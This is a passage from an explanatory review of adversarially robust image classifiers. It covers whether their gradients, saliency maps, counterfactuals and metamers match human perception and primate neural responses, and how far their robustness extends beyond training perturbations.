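This could have been a by-product of training, which keeps a robust network's output stable within ε of each image. To test this, Engstrom and colleagues limited how much the photograph could change. The robust network's activations stayed far from the target until the limit was much larger than the training ε. The method also reconstructed images of classes that were missing from the training data. Maximising a single activation produced recognisable patterns, which were the same whichever image the researchers started from.

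Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021) trained a simple generator to turn a network's activations back into images (*Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*). The generator reconstructed images better from a robust network's activations than from an ordinary network's.

These results show what information a representation retains, but the classifier may not use all of it, because the last layer can give any activation a weight close to zero. For example, a network could retain enough information from a chest X-ray to reconstruct every rib and still diagnose pneumonia from the marker.

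In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) included the last layer by working with class scores. To make a picture of a given class, they drew a blurry starting image from a bell-shaped distribution fitted to that class's photographs, then ran 60 steps of PGD to raise the class's score. On ImageNet, they trained the classifier on images altered by a Euclidean distance of up to 3, or about 2 grey levels per colour value if spread evenly. To generate images, they allowed a distance of 40, or about 26 grey levels. The results looked like the intended objects, although the classifier was only 45% accurate.

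Santurkar and colleagues scored the pictures in two ways. The Inception Score is high when another classifier labels the pictures confidently and they cover many classes. The robust classifier's pictures scored 259.0, ahead of 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. BigGAN did much better on this measure, with 7.4 against 36.0. Santurkar and colleagues point out that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples. These often fool other networks too, including the one that computes the Inception Score, so a network's confidence in a picture is weak evidence that the picture is realistic.

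Santurkar and colleagues trained a classifier, robust in the ∞ norm, to tell horses from zebras, and used it to turn zebras into horses. The method did not produce plausible horses, because the classifier seemed to associate "horse" with blue sky. The failure was still useful, since following the robust model's gradient exposed this shortcut. They blame the task, which is so simple that a network can solve it from the background, and recommend training on richer data. Many medical classifiers also have just two classes to separate.

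### Off-manifold robustness

Natural images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images, since random pixel values almost never make a photograph. Researchers often picture that part as a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Turning the head of a dog in a photo moves the image along the manifold, but adding static moves it off.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, use this picture to explain why robust networks' gradients look like objects. Let *g* be the gradient of one of the network's outputs at an image *x*. It has a part that lies along the manifold and a part, *g*<sub>off</sub>, at right angles to it. Adding a little random noise *u* changes the output by about *g*·*u*. If the noise has variance σ² in every pixel, the average squared change is σ²‖*g*‖². If we keep only the part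 of the noise that leaves the manifold, *u*<sub>off</sub>, the average squared change is σ²‖*g*<sub>off</sub>‖². Dividing one by the other gives, as the noise shrinks to zero,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|g\|^2}.$$

The left side is small if the network is more robust to changes that leave the manifold than to changes within it. The right side is small if the gradient lies nearly along the manifold. For example, if the gradient has length 3 along the manifold and length 1 off it, both sides equal 0.1. So a network has off-manifold robustness exactly when its gradients point towards other natural-looking images.

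The proof is short because the two properties are almost the same, and it does not explain why adversarial training should produce either. Srinivas and colleagues hypothesise that the reason is the need to classify training images correctly. The threat model allows perturbations equally in all directions, but the training images differ from one another along the manifold, so losing sensitivity there would reduce accuracy much more than losing it in other directions. They found off-manifold robustness in adversarially trained networks, in networks trained with a penalty on large gradients, and under randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's outputs over noisy copies of the image. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, had already found object-like gradients under randomised smoothing, so the effect does not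 depend on training against PGD.

Srinivas and colleagues divide each image into a signal, the pixels that carry information about the label, and a distractor, the pixels that carry none. In their example of cats and dogs photographed against varied backgrounds, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor. The researchers prove that the gradients of the best possible classifier lie entirely within the signal.

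The example works because the background is unrelated to the label. The definition of signal is purely statistical, so a hospital's marker that appears mostly on X-rays of pneumonia patients is also signal. An ideal classifier's gradient would highlight it. The theorem therefore concerns predictive features, whether core or spurious.

Srinivas and colleagues measured alignment without human judges by comparing each classifier's gradients with those of a generative model of images. Alignment rose with off-manifold robustness. They distinguish three regimes, weak, Bayes-aligned and excessive robustness, which affect alignment and accuracy differently, so a larger training ε does not guarantee more meaningful gradients.

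In 2023, Ganz, Kawar and Elad tested the converse by training networks to have aligned gradients and then measuring their robustness. According to Srinivas and colleagues, the experiments showed that even approximate alignment can make a network more robust. Each property can therefore lead to the other, but neither result shows that a network relies on the right evidence.

### Checking whether a saliency map is faithful

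A gradient that looks like a dog is a plausible explanation of the label "dog". To find out whether the explanation is also faithful, researchers need tests that don't depend on how the gradient looks.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed such a test in 2018. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, or trained a network on randomly shuffled labels, and computed the saliency maps again. A map that shows what a network has learned should change when that learning is gone. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli recount in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* that maps from several popular methods hardly changed, including guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, which researchers had designed to produce cleaner pictures than the plain gradient. The plain gradient passed the test, though its maps are noisy. A clean map can therefore show little more than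 the image's edges.

Passing the test only shows that a map depends on the network. Other tests remove the pixels that a map ranks highest and measure how much accuracy falls. But an image full of blank pixels is unlike anything in the training set, so accuracy may fall for that reason alone.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues introduced a method in 2019 that avoids this problem, called remove-and-retrain (ROAR). It blanks the same share of pixels in every training and test image, then trains a new network on the altered images. By this test, plain gradients from ordinary networks were no better than a random ranking of the pixels.

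But the new network may solve the task differently from the old one. Suppose a pneumonia classifier relies entirely on the marker, and its saliency map highlights the marker. If we blank out the marker and retrain, the new network can learn to use lung opacity instead. Accuracy then barely falls, so the map gets a poor score even though it correctly showed what the old network used.

A later test, ROAD, keeps the original network and fills in each removed pixel with a noisy average of its neighbours, so that the image stays closer to the images the network was trained on. It also takes much less computation, because it doesn't require training a new network for every map and every share of pixels removed.

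### DiffROAR and BlockMNIST

Shah and colleagues extended ROAR in 2021 by comparing the top of the ranking with the bottom. They ranked each image's pixels by the size of the gradient and made two training sets. One kept only the top *k*% of the pixels, and the other kept only the bottom *k*%. They then trained a new network on each set and subtracted the accuracies:

$$\text{DiffROAR}(k)=\text{Acc}(\text{top }k\%)-\text{Acc}(\text{bottom }k\%).$$

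A random ranking scores zero on average. If a network trained on the top 20% reaches 70% accuracy and one trained on the bottom 20% reaches 75%, the score is −5 points, which is worse than random.

Ordinary networks did badly. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, their gradients were no better than random for most values of *k*. On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, their scores were negative whenever *k* was below 40%, so a new network learned more from the pixels with the smallest gradients than from those with the largest. Ordinary networks scored above zero for every value of *k* only on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

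Adversarially trained networks scored much higher than ordinary ones on all four data sets, and their scores rose with the training ε. On SVHN, with *k* at 10%, the gap was roughly 10 to 30 points.

DiffROAR shares one of ROAR's weaknesses, because it shows which pixels would help a new network rather than which ones the original used. Shah and colleagues therefore built a data set, BlockMNIST, in which they knew which part of each image a network would need to identify the class. Each image consists of two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a square pattern of lines that is the same for both classes. Each block is equally likely to be on top.

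Ordinary and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy. Blanking the square pattern left almost every prediction unchanged, so both kinds of network relied on the digit alone. The robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit, while the ordinary networks' gradients also highlighted the square.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradient was highlighting places where a digit appears in other images, an effect they call feature leakage. They tested this with a version of the dataset in which the digit is always at the top. The ordinary networks' gradients then highlighted only the digit.

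They also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified data set. In its smallest version, each example has ten numbers. One of the first five is the label, +1 or −1, and the other nine numbers are zero. An ordinary network with one hidden layer can classify this data perfectly and still have equally large gradients at all five positions where the label might appear.

Simple arithmetic may explain why adversarial training helps here. The simplest solution is to add up the first five numbers, which gives all five the same slope. An attacker who can change each number by up to 0.35 can shift that sum by 1.75, enough to reverse its sign. To resist this attack, a network has to ignore numbers within 0.35 of zero and respond only to those farther away. Its slope is then zero at the four empty positions and large at the one that holds the label. When Shah and colleagues trained a network against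 this attack, its gradients highlighted only that position.

The ordinary BlockMNIST networks used exactly the right evidence, but their gradients gave a misleading map. So when a robust network's map looks cleaner than an ordinary network's, as in the first pictures, the two networks may be using the same features, and the robust network's gradient may just be easier to read.

A readable gradient is valuable in itself to someone auditing a model. But the square pattern in BlockMNIST is unrelated to the label, so the dataset contains no shortcuts and cannot be used to test whether a robust network would avoid one.

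### Smoothed maps and human trust

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, collected evidence on whether people trust a model more when its saliency maps are more faithful or when they look better. They trained three versions of each classifier, one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, and one with adversarial training plus a filter that slightly blurs the activations after the network's first block. The filter is meant to remove abrupt variations that make gradients jumpy.

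They measured faithfulness with ROAD, removing the highest-ranked pixels step by step and averaging the fall in the model's output. A higher score means that the pixels the map ranked highest have more effect on the output. They also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate maps for 20 images, ten from Fashion-MNIST and ten from CIFAR-10. The students, who did not know which model had produced which map, rated two statements from 1 to 5: that the map gave enough information to understand the decision, and that it made them trust the classification. ImageNette, the third data set, is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

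| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROAD score, Fashion-MNIST | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| ROAD score, CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| ROAD score, ImageNette | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Clean accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Clean accuracy, ImageNette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
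| Students' rating, enough information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Students' rating, trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

The ROAD scores in the table are for plain gradients, and adversarial training alone hardly changed them. It had a larger effect on integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a black image to the real one. Their scores rose from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.33 to 0.40 on ImageNette. Even these gains are hard to interpret, because the three models may differ in how sensitive they are to missing pixels, whichever pixels are removed. Removing random pixels from each model's input images would provide a baseline, but the published scores don't include one.

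The cleaner maps raised the students' trust from 2.02 to 3.08, even though the robust models were about ten points less accurate on the data sets the students saw. A hospital that judged models by how their saliency maps look could also end up trusting the less accurate ones more.

Some students described the robust models' maps as sharp but missing parts of the object's structure. When the students saw all three maps side by side, 58% found the smoothed model's the easiest to understand, 27% chose the adversarially trained model's and 15% chose the ordinary model's.

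Bhusal and colleagues also found that adversarial training made the maps steadier under random image noise, but less stable by a measure that divides the change in the map by the change in the model's raw scores. On Fashion-MNIST, that measure worsened from 11.03 to 13.12. Part of the rise could be an artefact, because a robust model's scores move less when the image changes, which makes the divisor smaller.

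### Counterfactual images

A saliency map shows where a model is sensitive, but not what would have to change there. A counterfactual image fills that gap by showing how the picture would have to differ for the model to give another answer. For a chest X-ray classified as pneumonia, it would be a similar X-ray that the model classifies as healthy. The usual method starts from an image *x*\* and a desired label *y*′, and solves

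$$\min_x\; r(x^{*},x)+\lambda\,\ell\big(f(x),y'\big),$$

where *r* measures the distance from the original, ℓ is the classification loss and λ sets the balance between them. An attacker solves the same problem. With an ordinary classifier and a distance measured in pixels, the result is usually an adversarial example, which changes the label without showing anything a person can interpret.

A robust classifier makes such solutions harder to find. Appachi Senthilkumar (2024), in *Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?*, tested this on small networks by measuring how far each counterfactual lay from the nearest real examples of the target class. The search for counterfactuals was designed to reflect what each network had learned. For handwritten digits, robust networks produced counterfactuals closer to real examples, and training against a stronger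 attack brought them closer still. For tabular data on house prices, robust networks had this advantage only near the boundary between the classes. The benefit seen with images may therefore not carry over to laboratory values or patient records.

*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) uses a robust network differently, to measure distance in a method for explaining ordinary classifiers. The method also needs a generator *G*, a network that turns a short list of numbers *z*, called a latent code, into a realistic image.

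To turn a cat into a dog, the method begins with the codes of the cat photograph and of any real dog, and places a series of codes between them. It then adjusts the intermediate codes to minimise

$$E=\frac12\sum_{i}\sum_{k}\frac{w_k}{\delta t}\,\big\|h_k(G(z_{i+1}))-h_k(G(z_i))\big\|_2^2 ,$$

where *h<sub>k</sub>* is the activation of the robust network's layer *k*, *w<sub>k</sub>* corrects for the layer's size, and δ*t* is the spacing between steps. A small *E* means that the robust network's activations change gradually from one image to the next. The resulting path is a geodesic, the shortest route by this measure. In a second phase, the method frees the dog end of the path and moves it towards the cat for as long as the classifier still returns "dog".

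The pictures are convincing because ears, muzzle and fur change while pose and background stay the same. Earlier methods produced more distortions and more invisible changes. Zaher and colleagues separately tested one of those earlier methods, which follows the classifier's gradient through the latent codes, on an ordinary and a robust classifier. The FID of the counterfactuals was 25.4 with the ordinary classifier and 13.2 with the robust one. This supports the claim that robust models' gradients lead towards realistic images, because FID does not rely on a robust network. The geodesic method reached a lower FID, 8.5, with an ordinary classifier.

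But making a counterfactual more realistic can make it less faithful to what the classifier uses. An ordinary classifier relies partly on patterns too faint to see. The geodesic method avoids such patterns, and its inventors count a counterfactual that uses them as a failure. Suppose a classifier of plant diseases, like the one they trained on photographs of leaves, detects disease from a faint trace of camera noise. The method would probably still show brown spots fading from the leaf. The classifier does give the final image the other label (in about 95% of cases on the animal photographs), but some of the visible changes may not have contributed to the change of label.

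### When one robust model judges another

Zaher and colleagues also used robust networks to score their results. They built the distance from a robust ResNet-50 and measured the results with a robust network of another design, Inception-V3, to keep the test separate from the method. For comparison, they also measured the distances with an ordinary network, VGG-16. The table gives the distance between each original and its counterfactual (lower is better) for the new method and for the best of the four older ones.

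| Images | Network that measures the distance | Geodesic method | Best older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | Robust Inception-V3 | 0.31 | 1.75 |
| Animals | Ordinary VGG-16 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Leaves | Robust Inception-V3 | 0.20 | 2.03 |
| Leaves | Ordinary VGG-16 | 0.34 | 0.45 |

The older method's counterfactuals of leaves are ten times as far from the originals as the new method's when distance is measured with the robust network, but only a third farther when it is measured with the ordinary one. Zaher and colleagues conclude that the robust measure reveals failures that the ordinary one does not. That may be true, but a method that minimises distance in one robust network's features will naturally do well when distance is measured with another robust network. Studies of adversarial examples that fool several networks suggest that robust networks of different designs share many features,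 so using a different design does not make the measure independent. The study includes no human ratings.

The argument is circular if it is meant to show that robust features are meaningful. It rests on the assumption that distances between robust features match human judgements of similarity, and the test uses those same distances to show that images made with robust features are similar. Neither the method nor the test can detect anything that adversarial training removes from both networks. If someone erased the faint haze of an early pneumonia from an X-ray, both robust networks might treat the two images as nearly identical, while a radiologist would see a sick patient and a healthy one. Zaher and colleagues warn that their measure is most reliable on images like those the robust network was trained on, which here are ImageNet photographs. Avoiding the circularity requires a standard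 that does not come from a robust network, such as the known answer in BlockMNIST or the judgements of people looking at the same images.

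## Do robust models and people judge the same images alike?

Someone who looks at a picture of a gradient usually knows which class it belongs to, and may see a dog's outline that a person without that hint would miss. In behavioural tests, researchers remove the hint by showing people an image without telling them how a model classified it. They ask what the image shows and count how often the answers match the model's.

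People and good classifiers mostly give ordinary photographs the same label, whatever features the classifier uses, so researchers learn little about those features from the agreement. They can learn more from images they compute from the model itself, which show what the model ignores and what it responds to.

### Model metamers

In colour vision, metamers are lights that differ physically but look the same because they excite the eye's receptors equally. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made the equivalent for neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activations as a photograph at some stage of a network, although its pixels may be completely different. If the network discards only information that people also discard, people should still recognise the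 photographed object in the metamer.

To make a metamer, the researchers recorded the activations *A* that a photograph produced at the chosen stage. They then started from random noise and adjusted its pixels over 24,000 gradient steps to shrink

$$\frac{\|A-A'\|}{\|A\|},$$

where *A*′ stands for the activations of the new image. These networks process an image in one direction, so two images that match at one stage also match at every later stage and receive the same label. Engstrom and colleagues had reconstructed photographs from robust networks in a similar way, but nobody had measured whether people could recognise such images. Feather and colleagues also matched the class scores at the final stage, so their test covers the last layer, which those reconstructions left out.

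Each participant saw 400 images, a mix of photographs and metamers, for 300 milliseconds each and sorted them into 16 categories, such as bear, clock or truck. Random guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time. In an earlier laboratory session with the same task, people classified 88.8% of natural photographs correctly.

People recognized metamers from ten standard networks less often at each later stage, and by the last stage they were close to guessing. Many late-stage metamers looked like noise, yet the networks classified them as well as they did the photographs. People did no better with metamers from networks trained without labels, or from networks trained on restyled images that made texture less useful.

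In the first comparison, people recognised the metamers of all five adversarially trained networks significantly more often than those of standard networks. Training on random changes of the same size as the adversarial ones did not have this effect. Every network's late-stage metamers were still harder for people to recognise than photographs. The 16-way choice also makes the networks look better than they are, because people can often pick the right category for a badly distorted image.

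Adversarial training teaches a network to label as "bear" any image that people can't tell apart from a photograph of a bear. Conversely, the metamer test checks whether people would call an image "bear" when the network can't tell it apart from the photograph. A network can do well at adversarial training and still fail the metamer test. For example, a pneumonia classifier could correctly ignore every change of four grey levels but also give the same output whether or not the picture contains lungs.

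This may be why greater robustness did not reliably make metamers more recognisable. Across 26 vision networks, robustness and recognisability had a correlation of 0.73, but most of that came from the difference between adversarially trained networks and the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two equally robust versions of AlexNet, an older network design. One filtered out fine detail before each reduction in resolution, and the other began with a stage modelled on the primary visual cortex. People recognised the first version's metamers much more often.

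### What one network ignores and others do not

Feather and colleagues then showed each network's metamers to the other networks, which generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet-50 but did better with those from robust networks. Across 219 network stages, the metamers that other networks recognised were largely those that people recognised. The researchers conclude that much of what a network ignores is specific to that network and not required by the task. On this reading, adversarial training removes some of these quirks.

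*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this reading. It describes a way to match one image to several networks at once by switching between them every few steps. Because the image has to match all the networks, it can't depend on the peculiarities of one. With a suitable procedure, even late-stage metamers became recognisable.

The search method also affects the result. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a gradient-free search to find images that a network treats as equivalent to a photograph. For late layers of standard networks, other networks recognised these images far more often than ordinary metamers, even though the images were farther from the photograph than the metamers were. A standard network therefore treats both recognisable and unrecognisable images as equivalent to the photograph, and different searches find them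 in different proportions. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not sample a network's metamers evenly.

An unrecognisable metamer is still a real counterexample, however the search found it. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that a model judges images as people do, since a network that copied its input would pass perfectly.

### Changes that alter what people see

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used PGD to alter photographs until a network changed its answer, then tested whether people changed theirs. Participants recruited online saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal.

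The largest changes in the main comparison had a Euclidean length of 30. A change of that length, spread evenly over a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, shifts each colour value by about 20 on a scale of 0 to 255. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and random changes of length 30 do not stop people from recognising the object.

Image changes computed on a standard ResNet-50 had almost no effect on people's answers. When the changes were computed on a robust ResNet-50, people reported something other than the original animal about 90% of the time. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by guessing. Blending in a photograph of the target animal, within the same limit, did not raise the rate above the baseline. The method also worked on pictures from the internet and social media, where people chose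 the intended animal 55% of the time.

The robust network was trained only against changes of length 3, a tenth as large, so adversarial training did not guarantee this result. The result is strong evidence that the network responds to some of the same things as people. But changes of 20 grey levels can add visible parts of another animal, so people who report a cat may be responding sensibly to new evidence for one.

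The match between people and robust models was incomplete. The researchers also tested the altered photographs on a second robust network with the same design but different starting weights. The alterations had to be about twice as large to change people's answers as often as this network's. Part of each alteration apparently affected the networks but not people.

The network adversarially trained with a limit of 3 influenced people more efficiently than those trained with limits of 1 or 10. Networks trained in the ∞ norm, which the main leaderboards use, were much worse at steering people towards a chosen animal than those trained with Euclidean limits.

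### Controlling neurons in monkeys

Other researchers have compared networks with the brain directly by recording neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, the last stage of the visual pathway that supports object recognition. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, devised a way to attack these neurons. They found that the neurons were about as sensitive to small adversarial changes as robustly trained networks are.

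In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) used this sensitivity to control neurons. On the first day, they recorded a monkey's neural responses to more than 10,000 images at about ten sites, each usually covering several neurons. Overnight, they fitted a weighted sum of a robust ResNet-50's activations to each site's responses and used PGD to alter new photographs. They showed the monkey the altered photographs the next day. In the simplest experiments, each photograph was meant to raise activity at one site without changing it at the others.

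One site fired between 54 and 294 times a second for unaltered photographs and averaged 514 for the altered ones, while activity at the other sites typically changed little. In experiments that targeted combinations of sites, the intended change was about 2.6 times as large as the unintended one. The network correctly predicted which combinations would be easier to activate, but it overestimated how far activity would rise.

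The altered photographs looked almost the same as the originals. The researchers suggest that many patterns of neural activity may correspond to one percept. If so, a network can be sensitive to the same things as a neuron without reaching the same judgement as the whole brain.

That study used only a robust network. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, compared a robust ResNet-50 with a standard one. The two networks predicted neurons' responses to natural photographs about equally well. The researchers then used each network to make series of images meant to raise or lower a neuron's firing in even steps. In the first monkey, the correlation between the intended and actual responses averaged 0.855 for the robust network and 0.470 for the standard one. In the second, the averages were 0.711 and 0.308.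 The robust network's images emphasised the contours of faces, while the standard network's emphasised textures such as hair and fur. Reznik and colleagues report that a larger study by the same group, released in 2026, again found stronger control with adversarially trained models.

In *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) use the linear regression that connects a network's features to a neuron to explain how two networks can predict equally well but differ so much in control. Suppose the neuron responds with a weight of 1 to a feature whose standard deviation in natural images is 1. It ignores a fine pattern whose standard deviation is only 0.1, but the regression wrongly gives that pattern a weight of 3. If the feature and the pattern vary independently, the prediction still has a correlation of 0.96 with the neuron's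 response to natural images.

To control the neuron, the researchers have to change the image in the direction of the weights, which adds three units of the useless pattern for every unit of the real feature. A step of length 1 raises the neuron's response by only 0.32, whereas the same step along the real feature would have raised it by 1. Wang and colleagues report that networks that fail to control neurons tend to produce such fine patterns. Adversarial training reduces the weight of directions in which natural images vary little, as Ilyas and colleagues showed for a simple classifier. This may be why robust networks do better.

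### Sounds that separate two models

Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2026), in *Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy*, found a similar hidden difference in hearing. An earlier version, *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy* (2025), compared two networks trained to recognise spoken words against background sounds, one with ordinary and one with adversarial training. Both predicted brain-scan responses to natural sounds about equally well, because their predictions were almost identical.

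The researchers therefore synthesised sounds for which the two networks' predictions varied strongly from sound to sound but were as unrelated as possible across the auditory cortex. They played these sounds to six new people in a scanner. The robust network predicted their responses slightly better than it had for natural sounds, while the standard network's accuracy fell almost to zero. The 2026 study confirmed that the robust network predicted responses substantially better in every region tested.

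Other comparisons with the brain are less favourable. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* compares how strongly the responses of a network and of a monkey's visual cortex to each image indicate one category rather than another. Nine robust models from RobustBench had an average correlation of 0.27 with the monkeys, slightly lower than that of standard models, but 0.69 with one another. Robust models can therefore resemble one another closely without resembling the brain. *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose differences between predictive encoding models* also reports that adversarial training made models of human brain responses more robust but less accurate.

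### Images on which robust models disagree

A robust network can judge images more like people do than a standard network does, and still differ from people a lot. To find out how much, researchers can compare robust networks with each other using controversial stimuli, which are images computed to make two models give different answers. At most one of the two models can match a person's answer, so each image can show which model agrees with that person.

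Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte used this method in 2020 on handwritten digits and small photographs. When a robust model disagreed with a standard one, people tended to agree with the robust model. When two robust models disagreed, people often couldn't recognise anything in the image. The second result is weak evidence about the models' categories, because a classifier trained to distinguish dogs from cats was never trained to reject pictures that show neither.

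Reznik and colleagues avoided most such images by searching among the outputs of BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet. They gave two classifiers different target classes, *a* and *b*, and looked for an image *x* that minimised

$$-\log f_1(a\mid x)-\log f_2(b\mid x),$$

where *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub> are the probabilities that the two classifiers assign. If one gives "lion" 90% and the other gives "race car" 90%, the sum is 0.21. If the second gives "race car" only 1%, the sum is 4.7.

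The search varied 130 numbers that the generator turns into an image. Of these, 128 controlled the image's appearance and two controlled the mixture of classes. The search tried 22 candidates in each round and used the results to choose the next 22, for up to 500 rounds. It used no gradients, so gradient masking could not distort its results.

The four classifiers were ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-L, ViT-B and Swin-L, all adversarially trained on ImageNet with ε = 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. They form six pairs, and the eight classes, ranging from golden retriever to container ship, give 56 ways to assign two different targets to each pair. The researchers kept the three most controversial images for each combination of pair and targets, which gave 1,008 images.

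Sixty participants each judged 168 of these images, so ten people saw each one. Participants chose between the two target classes, with no time limit, and rated their choice as certain, hesitating or guessing. They did not know that the labels came from models. The table shows how well different predictors matched an individual participant's choices.

| Predictor | Images | Agreement with a participant |
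|---|---|---|
| The four classifiers | Those made to target the classifier | 48.6–51.3% |
| The same four classifiers | Those made with two of the other three | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 other robust models | All | 60.7–73.2%, mean 67.3% |
| Another participant | All | 81.3% on average |
| Majority of the nine other participants | All | 85.9% |

On the images that targeted each classifier, each participant's choice matched the majority of the others 85.0 to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers did not agree with people more often when the answer was clear to people. Agreement was 45.3 to 54.5% on images that all ten participants classified the same way, and 48.0 to 52.6% on choices that participants rated as certain.

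Some models' judgments weakly resembled people's once confidence was taken into account. Reznik and colleagues used a score from −1 to 1 that is higher when a model is more confident in the same answers that people are more confident in. ResNet-101 scored 0.102 and ConvNeXt-L 0.148, both significantly above zero. The scores of the two transformers, Swin-L and ViT-B, did not differ significantly from zero.

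### Did the test set the models up to fail?

One objection is that the researchers built the images to make models fail, and the design does fix part of the result. The two targeted models always give opposite answers, so every participant agrees with exactly one of them. The four models' scores must therefore average about 50%, however good or bad the models are.

But an individual model could score above or below 50%. If one of the four had judged the images as people do, participants would have agreed with it in most of its disagreements with the other models. Reznik and colleagues simulated this by using each model in turn to generate the participants' choices, with enough random variation to match how much real people disagreed with each other. The model used to generate the choices scored between 85.5 and 87.9%, far higher than any model scored in the real experiment.

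The targeted scores thus show that none of the four is a good model of how people judge these images, but they do not measure how often the models err. A search could find errors even in a model that rarely made them, and the researchers kept only the most controversial results of at least eight searches per combination. On everyday photographs, the models would agree with people much more often.

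The other 17 models are a fairer comparison because nobody used them to make or choose the images. Their average agreement with a participant was 14 points lower than that between two participants, so their disagreement with people goes beyond the normal variation between individuals. These images may be unusually hard for them because they share some weaknesses with the four targeted models, but those weaknesses would still be differences from people.

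People might have peculiarities that a targeted search would expose. Nobody can test this properly, because the search relies on responses from the system it targets, and a person can't judge thousands of candidate images for every final one. This makes the comparison between people and the targeted model uneven. Comparing people with the 17 other models avoids this problem because the images targeted neither group.

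Among those 17 models, agreement with people was not significantly correlated with robust accuracy, clean accuracy or model size. The six correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15. With so few models, the analysis could have missed a moderate relationship, but Feather and colleagues, using a quite different test, also found no significant relationship among adversarially trained networks.

The study included no standard models, so it can't show whether adversarial training brought these models closer to people. It also covered only models trained in the ∞ norm. Euclidean training worked much better in the experiments on human perception, so the result may not apply equally to all robust models.

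### How partial agreement and large disagreement fit together

A simple picture reconciles these results. Suppose that people judge whether an image shows a dog or a cat from some evidence *s*, which is positive for a dog and negative for a cat. Model 1 uses the same evidence plus some of its own, *p*<sub>1</sub>, that means nothing to people:

$$e_1=s+p_1 .$$

An attack on this model changes both terms. If the attack is large enough, people see the change in *s* and switch from "dog" to "cat" along with the model. But part of the attack changes *p*<sub>1</sub> instead, which would explain why people need a larger change than a similar model does before they switch. For a metamer that matches the model's final scores, only the total has to be right, and *p*<sub>1</sub> can supply most of it, so people may see no dog at all. If adversarial training makes *p*<sub>1</sub> harder to change, the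 search for a metamer has to rely more on *s*, and the metamer becomes easier to recognise.

We can add a second model with private evidence *p*<sub>2</sub>. A search for images on which the two models disagree can make *p*<sub>1</sub> strongly positive and *p*<sub>2</sub> strongly negative and leave *s* on either side of zero. People will agree with each other, because they all use *s*, but they will agree with each model about half the time. A third model has private evidence that the search did not target, so *s* determines more of its answers. It will agree with people more often than chance but less often than people agree with each other.

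Adversarially trained models can still use such private evidence because the training constrains them only within a few grey levels of their training images. A generated image that looks partly like a lion and partly like a race car can lie far outside that range, where the training objective does not directly set the boundary between the two categories. Reznik and colleagues therefore do not expect higher RobustBench scores alone to bring models closer to human judgement, and suggest trying generative classifiers, which learn what images of each class look like.

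## What do robust models do outside the perturbations they were trained on?

Adversarial training directly constrains a network only on and very near its training images, and almost all possible images lie elsewhere. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each). The images within 8 grey levels of a given photograph make up at most about one in $10^{3618}$ of all images of that size. Training on 300 million synthetic images, as the current CIFAR-10 leader does, still leaves almost all possible images outside that range of any training image.

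Experiments confirm that the protection is mostly local. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) found that adversarially trained models resist mainly the type of attack used in their training, so protection in one norm carries over poorly to another. *Better the Devil you Know* (2019) found that these models withstand attacks much less well when the attacks start from images unlike the training data than when they start from familiar images. According to *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020), most methods for keeping a network's confidence low on unfamiliar images fail once an attacker searches near such an image for a confident answer. The exceptions either train against that search or come with a guarantee.

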